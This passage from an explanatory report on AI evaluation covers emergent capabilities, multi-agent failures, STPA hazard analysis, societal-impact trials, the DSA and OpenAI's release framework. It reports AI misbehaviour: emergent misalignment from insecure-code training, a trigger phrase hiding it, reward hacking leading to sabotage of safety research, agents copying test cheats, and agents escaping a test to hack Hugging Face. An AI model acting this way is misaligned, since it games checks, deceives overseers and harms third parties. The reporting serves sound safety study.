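Later work partly supports both positions. In 2024, Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their training error fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes giving small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size. In some cases, this made it possible to predict the jump for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. All these forecasts need a test for the ability in question. Nobody had a test for what OpenAI's long-running model would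 do after an hour of looking for a way out of its sandbox, so there were no results to extrapolate from.

### Traits that come from unrelated training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave none. On a larger set of questions, fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

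The flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause this. When Betley and colleagues trained the model on the same code but had the user ask for insecure examples for a computer security class, the model stayed well behaved. A reviewer who checked only the code in the two training sets could not have predicted which one would make the model misbehave.

Broad misalignment of this kind is easy to detect if testers look for it. If a model gives bad answers to suitable questions 6% of the time, asking 50 of them has a 95% chance of producing at least one bad answer. But a tester who plans tests around what changed, as engineers do after a repair, would check the code the model writes and might never ask it about humanity. If the symptom chatbot's maker trains the model further on hospital notes, it should repeat its tests of honesty and general conduct as well as its tests of triage.

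Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase, which made its misalignment much harder to detect. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time otherwise. A tester who didn't know the phrase could ask 800 questions and still have at least a 45% chance of seeing no misaligned answers. If a model can tell tests from real use, signs of real use could act as a trigger in the same way.

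A developer can also cause emergent misalignment by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and also began to sabotage safety research and hide its aims. After ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved as an agent. This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubt that a model's answers predict what it will do as an agent.

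### When agents copy one another

Interaction can change behaviour without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognises the faulty test and returns the answer needed to pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

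When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, and an automatic check labelled each piece of code accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The contrast between 94% and 4% probably overstates the teammate's influence. The teams produced their own records, so accepted cheats would have appeared more often on problems where cheating was easy. When Vaid planted the records instead, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The 44% is probably so high because the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that statement led 30 of 68 agents to cheat without seeing any teammate's work.

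The effect is still large, and it differs between models. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Catching the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat had been accepted than after. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the record carried no label and 82% cheated when it marked the cheat as accepted.

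Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. A tester who used only the second problem would have concluded that cheating doesn't spread. Vaid used only programming problems that no agent could solve honestly, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

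A rough calculation shows how far tests of single agents can underestimate cheating in a group. If 16 agents each cheat 7% of the time, the chance that at least one cheats is 69% (1 − 0.93¹⁶). If one does, the check accepts its work, and the other agents then cheat 94% of the time, about 15 of the 16 will be cheating in the next round. The test of single agents was accurate only for agents with no teammates' work to read.

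### When no agent owns the problem

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, which was impossible. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so even a perfect program that treated only 27 of the 28 would cost

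(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445 a patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, programs written by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by one agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how a team would do on another task.

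Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed fewer missed patients, and when they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem. Each programmer kept to its own module, which is usually what a developer wants. When the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. That analysis is only suggestive, because the language model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same behaviours explained less of the gap.

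Better evidence comes from tests that changed who was responsible for safety. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

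Agents that work for different people face a further difficulty because they don't share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team achieved 30% when its agents could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't. In larger teams, many agents never acted.

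In another setting, agents placed group orders for food or travel, and one user had a special request. The request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of team runs, but that agent had it in view at checkout in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then met the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the orders were rerun without the rule.

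In a simulated clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients more successfully when the agents couldn't message one another. For teams that could message, clearer booking instructions raised the success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. The agents were already able to do the task, so a test of ability would not have shown why the teams failed.

Agents can also interfere with one another without communicating. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a traffic experiment in which 129 of 240 participants averaged less than 60 minutes, but no AI agent did. The suggested cause is that copies of one model respond alike to the same warning. Avoiding a road after a warning is sensible for one driver, but it causes delays if every agent does it. Testing one copy at a time would not reveal these delays.

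### How STPA treats the whole system

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, safety engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards that come from interactions in systems that combine software, machines and people. In *STPA Handbook* (2018), they point out that testing parts separately works only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system. Vaid's agents clearly did not meet this condition.

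One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut off the engines on landing. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, yet the software treated a false signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

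STPA has four steps. Suppose a small company gives its office work to three AI agents. One reads email, one keeps the supplier records and one pays invoices. A finance manager supervises them.

The analyst begins with the losses that the people involved want to prevent, such as stolen money or leaked private information. She then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that money goes to an account nobody has confirmed. Reversing it gives the safety constraint that money may go only to confirmed accounts.

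Next she draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The manager sets the agents' instructions, and the payments agent operates the bank software. The diagram shows that the manager gets information about a payment only after it has gone out.

In the third step of STPA, the analyst checks each action in the diagram for four ways it could be unsafe. Here they are for the action of paying.

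| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it | The insurance bill goes unpaid and the cover lapses |
| The agent takes it when it shouldn't | The agent pays into an account that nobody has confirmed |
| The agent takes it too early or too late | The agent pays before reading that the invoice is disputed |
| The agent stops too soon or goes on too long | A monthly payment continues after the contract ends |

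Finally, she looks for causes. A fraudster might pose as a supplier and send new bank details. The email agent passes the message on, the records agent updates the account number, and the payments agent pays the account on record. All three follow their instructions and would pass their own tests, but the records agent leaves checking to the payment stage, and the payments agent treats the records as correct. The company could have the bank software refuse to pay any account that has changed since a person last confirmed it. This would also stop payments to accounts that were wrongly changed in some way the analyst hadn't thought of.

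In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) similarly analysed a single calendar agent. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why, although no attacker is involved. The researchers propose software outside the model that enforces rules against including private details in outgoing email. An automatic checker found leaks in a simplified mathematical model of the agent without these rules, but none with them. The guarantee depends on private information being labelled correctly.

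### What STPA finds that tests miss

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems, one of which warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. They found that even if the warnings were acceptably accurate, a doctor could misdiagnose a baby by misreading them or trusting them too much. An accuracy test of the model would not reveal this hazard. The control diagram also led them to ask whether doctors are allowed to ignore a warning. If the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the software is in effect directing them, and a false alarm becomes more dangerous.

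Analysts can begin STPA before there is anything to test, and it covers people and organisations as well as software. Rismani and colleagues found a lack of feedback between the teams that collect data and those that build models, which no test of the finished model would show directly. But they didn't check their list of hazards against later accidents, so the study shows that analysts can use STPA on AI, but not how many hazards they would miss.

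Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found every cause that older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. They invented the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that analysts have only recently begun to use STPA on the newest models, so evidence on them is thin. It also proposes a constraint that would help with abilities nobody predicted. If a model turns out to be more capable than its safeguards assume, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

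STPA describes interactions as control and feedback, and Rismani and colleagues concede that this captures social influence poorly. This is a weakness for analysing teams of agents. The cheating agent in Vaid's experiments had no authority over the others, so an analyst might draw no arrow between them in the STPA diagram. A careful analyst could still notice that the automatic check gave false feedback by accepting code that broke the rules, but would be less likely to guess that a cheat would spread even when the check rejected it.

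### Why STPA gives no probabilities

Leveson (2024), in *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, argues that a bad risk estimate may be worse than none. Older methods can assign a probability to a valve breaking, but not to a design mistake or a missing requirement, so they tend to leave those out. She also thinks that people are terrible at estimating risk and that nobody has shown that probabilistic risk assessment works. She suggests ranking hazards by how well engineers could control or mitigate them.

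Leveson's example is a tank with two relief valves, the second a backup. Suppose each valve fails once in 1,000 uses. A fault tree that treats the failures as independent gives a one in a million chance that both fail. But in one of her scenarios, the software sends the first valve a command to open and reports to the operator that it has opened, without checking. If the valve has stuck, the operator sees no reason to open the second one. The chance that the pressure isn't released is therefore about one in 1,000, even if the backup valve would have worked. An analyst could add this path to the fault tree, but would have to notice it first.

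The argument is strong against false precision but weaker against numbers in general. The company with the office agents can't afford to fix everything, so it has to judge whether fraud or a lapsed insurance policy deserves attention first. It can't work out which is more likely, or which would cost more, from how easily it could prevent each one. Leveson and Thomas also object that software failures don't follow a probability distribution as wear in a machine part does. That is less true of language models, which can give different answers to the same request, so testers can measure how often a model fails under given conditions.

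STPA can suggest which conditions to test. The company could send its three agents 1,000 simulated emails with changed bank details and count how many lead to a payment. If none did, the failure rate for similar emails would be below about 0.3%, by the 3/n rule. The test would not measure the risk from any path that the analyst left out of the diagram, and Leveson accepts that analysts can never be sure they have found every path.

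## Can effects on society be assessed before release?

Before releasing a system, developers can study how people use it, though they seldom do. They can't observe its effects on a society until much of that society is using it, so assessments of those effects rely on small trials, forecasts and comparisons with older technologies. Experts can at least estimate each step in a risk model for cyberattacks, but there is no agreed list of the steps by which chatbots might weaken people's skills or change who gets hired.

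### From the model to society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts safety tests into three levels. Capability tests examine the model and its parts, human interaction tests examine people using it, and systemic impact tests examine the society, economy or natural environment around it.

For the symptom chatbot, the tester's 2,000 written cases belong to the first level, and watching patients use the app at home belongs to the second. The third level would require measuring how long everybody waits in emergency departments, including people who have never opened the app. Each level needs more people, more time and more information from outside the company than the one before.

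Weidinger and colleagues gathered all the evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023 and found few at the second and third levels. Coverage was patchy even at the first level. Of 83 evaluations of how AI systems portray or insult groups of people, 60 tested only text. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that some society-wide effects may stay unknown until after release.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, similarly distinguish between a system's immediate output, the longer-term results of using it, and broader changes that follow from AI's role in society. In their scheme, verification and validation can assess the longer-term results, for instance by checking whether a product does what its vendor claims. Only programme evaluation, which governments use to find out whether a policy worked, can assess the broader changes. But it usually needs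 a programme that is already running.

### What people do with a good answer

The best-known evidence about the second level comes from a randomised trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. The researchers gave scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked what the problem might be and what the person should do. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Nature Asia reports these results:

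| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Tested alone, the models were excellent at naming the condition but much less reliable about what to do. People who used them chose the right action no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people using search engines identified it more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than people using the models.

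People left out symptoms or mentioned them one at a time, and some ignored a model's correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described to GPT-4o symptoms of the same condition, bleeding around the brain. One reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and was advised to seek immediate help. The other called it a "terrible headache" and was advised to rest in a dark room for a possible migraine.

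*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a paper from August 2026, explains why written cases miss this problem. Whoever writes a case has already decided which facts matter and put them in order. That is much of what a doctor does when interviewing a patient, and a model can do well on written cases without doing it.

The trial is a limited guide to today's products because its participants were acting out scenarios and weren't ill or frightened, and its models date from 2024. A newer study suggests that better interviewing by the chatbot would help. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom chatbot. The user led the conversation in one version, and the model asked for more information in the other four. Those four were on average about 28% more accurate, judged by whether the model's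 five suggested diagnoses included the one the participant later reported receiving from a health professional.

Breda and colleagues scored the model's list, not what people concluded or did, so their study does not replicate the Oxford trial. They found a way to get more information into the model, but did not test whether people act sensibly on its output. A Chinese trial that comes closer randomly assigned people to look up symptoms with the language model DeepSeek or with a search engine. It finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, according to *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. The registry record describes the design but includes no findings.

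First-level results can also depend on how the question is asked. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's health product recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies, in a test of 60 written cases presented in 16 ways. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested other models on similar cases and found that the measured failures depended partly on the format, such as whether the model had to choose one of four letters or could answer freely.

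The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls for trials with real users before deployment, as with new medicines. Such trials are quite feasible for a product like the symptom chatbot. Wrong decisions are common, so a trial with about a thousand people can show whether the app improves their decisions, though it can't show much about rare injuries.

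### A small harm among a billion users

If an AI system with a billion users raised the yearly rate of some serious harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 users, few of them would notice, but there would be 100,000 more cases a year.

To detect the change, researchers could randomly give the system to n people and withhold it from another n. They would expect 0.0002n cases in the first group and 0.0001n in the second, a difference of 0.0001n. Chance makes that difference vary, with a standard deviation of about √(0.0003n). Researchers usually want at most a 5% risk of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. This requires the expected difference to be about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 + 0.84):

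0.0001n = 2.8 × √(0.0003n)

n ≈ 235,000

The trial would therefore need to follow 470,000 people for a year to compare about 47 cases with about 24. Trials of other harms would need very different numbers of people.

| Cases per 10,000 without AI | With AI | Extra cases among a billion users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 900,000 | 10,600 |
| 1 | 2 | 100,000 | 235,000 |
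| 10 | 11 | 100,000 | 1.6 million |
| 100 | 101 | 100,000 | 15.6 million |

The number of added victims is the same in the last three rows, but the effect is harder to detect the more common the harm already is, because ordinary variation hides it. Many of the social harms people worry about resemble the one in the bottom row, since loneliness, depression and unemployment were all widespread before chatbots.

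A smaller trial with no bad outcomes offers little reassurance. If none of 1,298 users came to serious harm, the upper limit on the rate under the 3/n rule would be about 0.23%, or 2.3 million cases among a billion users.

Researchers can run a smaller trial if they know who is vulnerable. If all the extra harm falls on 1% of users, whose rate of harm rises from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 of those users in each group would be enough. Researchers can also count a more common event that tends to precede the harm, as Bean and colleagues did by scoring decisions instead of injuries. The trial itself doesn't test the assumptions behind these shortcuts, which concern who is at risk and how often a bad decision leads to an injury.

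Even an enormous trial of this kind would miss some effects. If the symptom chatbot lengthens the queue at the local hospital, people randomly denied the app wait longer too, so comparing the two groups would show no difference in waiting times, however long they became. To measure such effects, researchers would have to give the app to some towns and not others, and the number of towns would then matter more than the number of residents.

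### Field tests

NIST has tried to test a single product in several ways. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) combines model testing, which checks claimed capabilities, with red teaming and field testing, in which people use the application normally. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Annotators judged the conversations, and the testers answered questionnaires.

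NIST combined these judgements in "measurement trees". Individual ratings sit at the bottom, and each level above summarises the one below, up to an overall score for how well the application works in different contexts. A reader who doubts the score can trace it back to the ratings that produced it. *Branching Out* (2025), which presents the method, draws on the perceptions of only 19 field testers. A problem that none of them encountered could still affect up to about 15% of users. The paper also doesn't rank the models, because the scores didn't yet account for measurement uncertainty.

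Despite its name, ARIA mostly measures the second level. It may later expand to cover wider effects, such as those on the workforce, according to NIST's companion document. ARIA is also not a pass-or-fail test. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the evaluation plan says ARIA is not a certification programme.

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose a much larger project, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME). Panels of thousands of people would work through realistic tasks online with commercial AI systems, while scripted programs ran the same tasks without people. Comparing the results would show how much of a system's ability remains when people use it, much as the Oxford trial did for medicine. FRAME would also record when people ignore the system, correct it or return to their old way of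 working. Repeated rounds could detect slower changes, such as changes in how people look for information.

FRAME could make second-level tests cheaper and easier to compare, but so far it is only a plan. Participants would describe their own sessions, so they couldn't report errors they didn't notice, though logs and an automated judge might catch some of these. The tasks would also be safe stand-ins for high-stakes ones. Because FRAME would test commercial systems, its results would usually arrive in time to help a hospital decide whether to buy a product, but too late to help the developer decide whether to release it.

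### Forecasts, simulated people and staged release

In an impact assessment, the people responsible for a system identify who it will affect and how, before anyone uses it. Canada's government requires one for many of its automated decision systems. Officials answer questions on topics such as the stakes of the decision, whether its effects are reversible, and how vulnerable the affected people are. The resulting score puts the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements, such as outside review and more human involvement. Strong safeguards reduce the score by 15%, so a system at 55% of the maximum would drop to about 47% and move from the third level to the second.

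The questionnaire makes officials think about people they might have overlooked, but its score is based on their answers and doesn't measure the system's effects. The questionnaire also has to be answered for a specific use, such as screening benefit claims, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one.

With simulated populations, developers may be able to assess a product's effects on society by experiment instead of by questionnaire. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model simulate each person. On a standard social survey, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. A developer could release a product to such a population thousands of times without putting real people at risk.

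Predicting someone's answers to established survey questions is easier than predicting how a new technology will change that person over several years, because the second prediction has no existing answers to check against. Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients in their scenarios, but the simulations didn't predict how real people would fail. Copies of one model also tend to respond alike, as in the traffic experiment, so a simulated society may be less varied than a real one.

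In a staged release, a developer gives the system to gradually more people and watches what happens. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February and larger ones over the following nine months, ending with the full 1.5 billion in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave outside researchers time to study the smaller versions, but it couldn't show what would happen once hundreds of millions of people used much better models every day.

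Staged release helps with sample size. A company with a billion users can test a new version on 1% of them, or 10 million people, which is enough to detect most of the effects in the table. But the company sees conversations, and the harm may appear only in hospital or divorce records. It would need permission to link the two. It would also have to wait for the harm to develop while its competitors release their own models.

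### The record under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on society. They must assess "systemic risks", including illegal content and negative effects on elections, public health, children and fundamental rights, every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They then have to reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit, and publish a report.

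These companies had an easier task than the developer of a new AI model, because their products had been running for years and they held detailed records of what hundreds of millions of people did. Their first reports, published in November 2024, were still disappointing. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, an alliance of campaigning and research organisations, reviewed them in early 2025 and complained that the companies wrote mainly about harmful posts by users and much less about their own designs, such as the programs that choose what each person sees. The reports also gave outsiders too little data to judge whether the safeguards worked, and little sign that the companies had seriously consulted the people affected.

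The European Commission, which enforces the law, shares campaigners' criticism of at least one report. In July 2025 it issued a preliminary finding that the shopping platform Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. The Commission had testers buy goods on Temu and concluded that shoppers there were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys and small electronics. This modest test was more informative than Temu's written assessment.

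The duty to assess before launch has had one clear success. In April 2024 TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos, without first submitting a risk assessment. The Commission opened proceedings over its possible addictive effects, especially on children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August promised never to bring them back in the EU. The Commission didn't have to prove that the rewards had harmed anyone, because the missing assessment was itself a possible breach of the law. The case also involved one feature with an obvious hazard, which TikTok could switch off, whereas a general-purpose model has no such feature.

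### Finding the cause afterwards

Evidence gathered after release doesn't always settle how an AI system has affected society. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and four years later economists still disagree about whether AI has made it harder for young people to find jobs, even though governments collect employment data every month.

In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found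 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the studies cover different countries and count different things. A firm can hire fewer beginners and keep the same headcount if fewer people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, don't report a general loss of jobs either.

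The harder problem is estimating what would have happened without AI. Economists usually compare occupations exposed to AI with others. In an invented example, if hiring of young people fell by 20% in exposed jobs and by 8% elsewhere, they might attribute the 12-point difference to AI. That is right only if hiring would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. If those changes account for 8 of the 12 points, AI accounts for the other 4.

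AI may also affect employment in the comparison group. Graduates who can't find work as programmers may take jobs in shops, which raises employment in the unexposed occupations and widens the gap between the two groups without any further loss of jobs. "Exposure" is itself an estimate of which tasks AI could do, and is a poor measure of which firms use it. Better records of firms' AI use would help, as would comparing more countries with different economic histories.

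Even a perfect estimate of AI's effect on employment would not show the effect of one release. By the time employment figures are published, several companies have released many models, and employers have switched between them. A developer deciding on its next model needs to know how much difference that model will make, given that rivals will offer something similar. That difference may be close to zero for each release, even if the releases together transform a profession.

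### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its consequences to justify doing so. By the time they know, they have built their work and habits around it, and "control has become costly and slow". For example, city planners could have planned for fewer cars in 1910, when nobody foresaw the traffic, but doing so now would require rebuilding the city.

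Chatbots can become entrenched within months. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been available for about fifteen months. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the model, so OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

Some people argue that developers must assess society-wide effects before release, since that is when they have the most control. Developers also choose, and earn money from, the designs that produce some of those effects. Others reply that the release decision is the wrong place to address these effects, because the evidence is so weak that the decision would be a guess, and because delay postpones benefits such as medical advice for people with no doctor. If AI does reduce jobs for beginners, governments can respond with training or taxes, and a company cannot provide either by holding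 back a model. It is also doubtful that a company should decide how many lost jobs are acceptable, and Khlaaf and West's case for democratic deliberation seems especially strong here.

Responsibility for assessing these effects tends to be divided. Weidinger and colleagues propose that developers test capabilities, that application makers and public authorities study human interaction, and that governments and other public bodies take on most of the assessment of society-wide effects. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers tracked under its framework for severe risks, and said it would address the problem in other ways, including limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. This division is sensible for unemployment but less so for persuasion or emotional dependence, which a developer can measure in a few hundred people and reduce by changing the model.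 Those effects belong in the release decision even when their consequences for society are unknown.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct if they prove to be mistakes. For AI, his advice favours releasing in stages, agreeing beforehand on what would trigger a withdrawal, and giving outside researchers data from the first day. It also counts against irreversible releases, such as offering a model for download, because a company can't recall the copies the way it can withdraw a chatbot from its own servers.

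## How do developers turn the evidence into a release decision?

Most large AI developers have published a policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, and these policies are similar. The developer runs capability evaluations and compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has committed to add safeguards or halt. If the model crosses the threshold, engineers add safeguards and test them, and a committee judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. Much of the committee's evidence comes from tests, but deciding how much risk to accept requires its own judgment.

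### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI adds a danger to this list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Most society-wide effects fail at least one condition because they build up slowly and are hard to measure.

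Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing way to cause severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented way to cause severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests with pass marks set in advance and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The scores inform this decision, but the group uses "holistic judgment" and can ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which matches each way the model could cause severe harm with the safeguards against it and assesses the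 residual risk. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a committee of the board, makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation.

| Question | What tests supply | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Scores, and attacks that worked in a laboratory | Whether the results fit a threshold written in words |
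| Do the safeguards work? | The share of attacks they stopped | Whether real attackers will be more persistent or inventive |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Very little | How much harm to tolerate, and in return for what |

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff must choose a measure of success for each safeguard, but the framework gives no numbers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". An engineer might instead require that skilled attackers succeed in fewer than one attempt in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 representative attempts without a success would support that claim with 95% confidence. Such a figure could give false comfort, since attackers learn, but a company that sets it before testing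 can't easily relax the requirement after a disappointing result.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The clause makes some sense, because a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can use another model. But if every developer adopted it, all their safeguards could end up only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company.

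### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. This was sensible because tests can miss a dangerous ability, and a developer that waited for proof would often act too late.

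OpenAI was already dealing with a separate incident: its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The model went on general release two days later.

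A model counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's evidence included the browser attack that took Astra 41 hours and an attack on an operating system, in which Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. Astra also found and used two unknown flaws during a benchmark meant to test it on known ones.

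These results leave little doubt that Astra can attack some well-protected systems. But they come from only a few systems, and no test can settle whether a few successes imply an ability to attack "many". OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation, even though the designation brought delay and extra cost.

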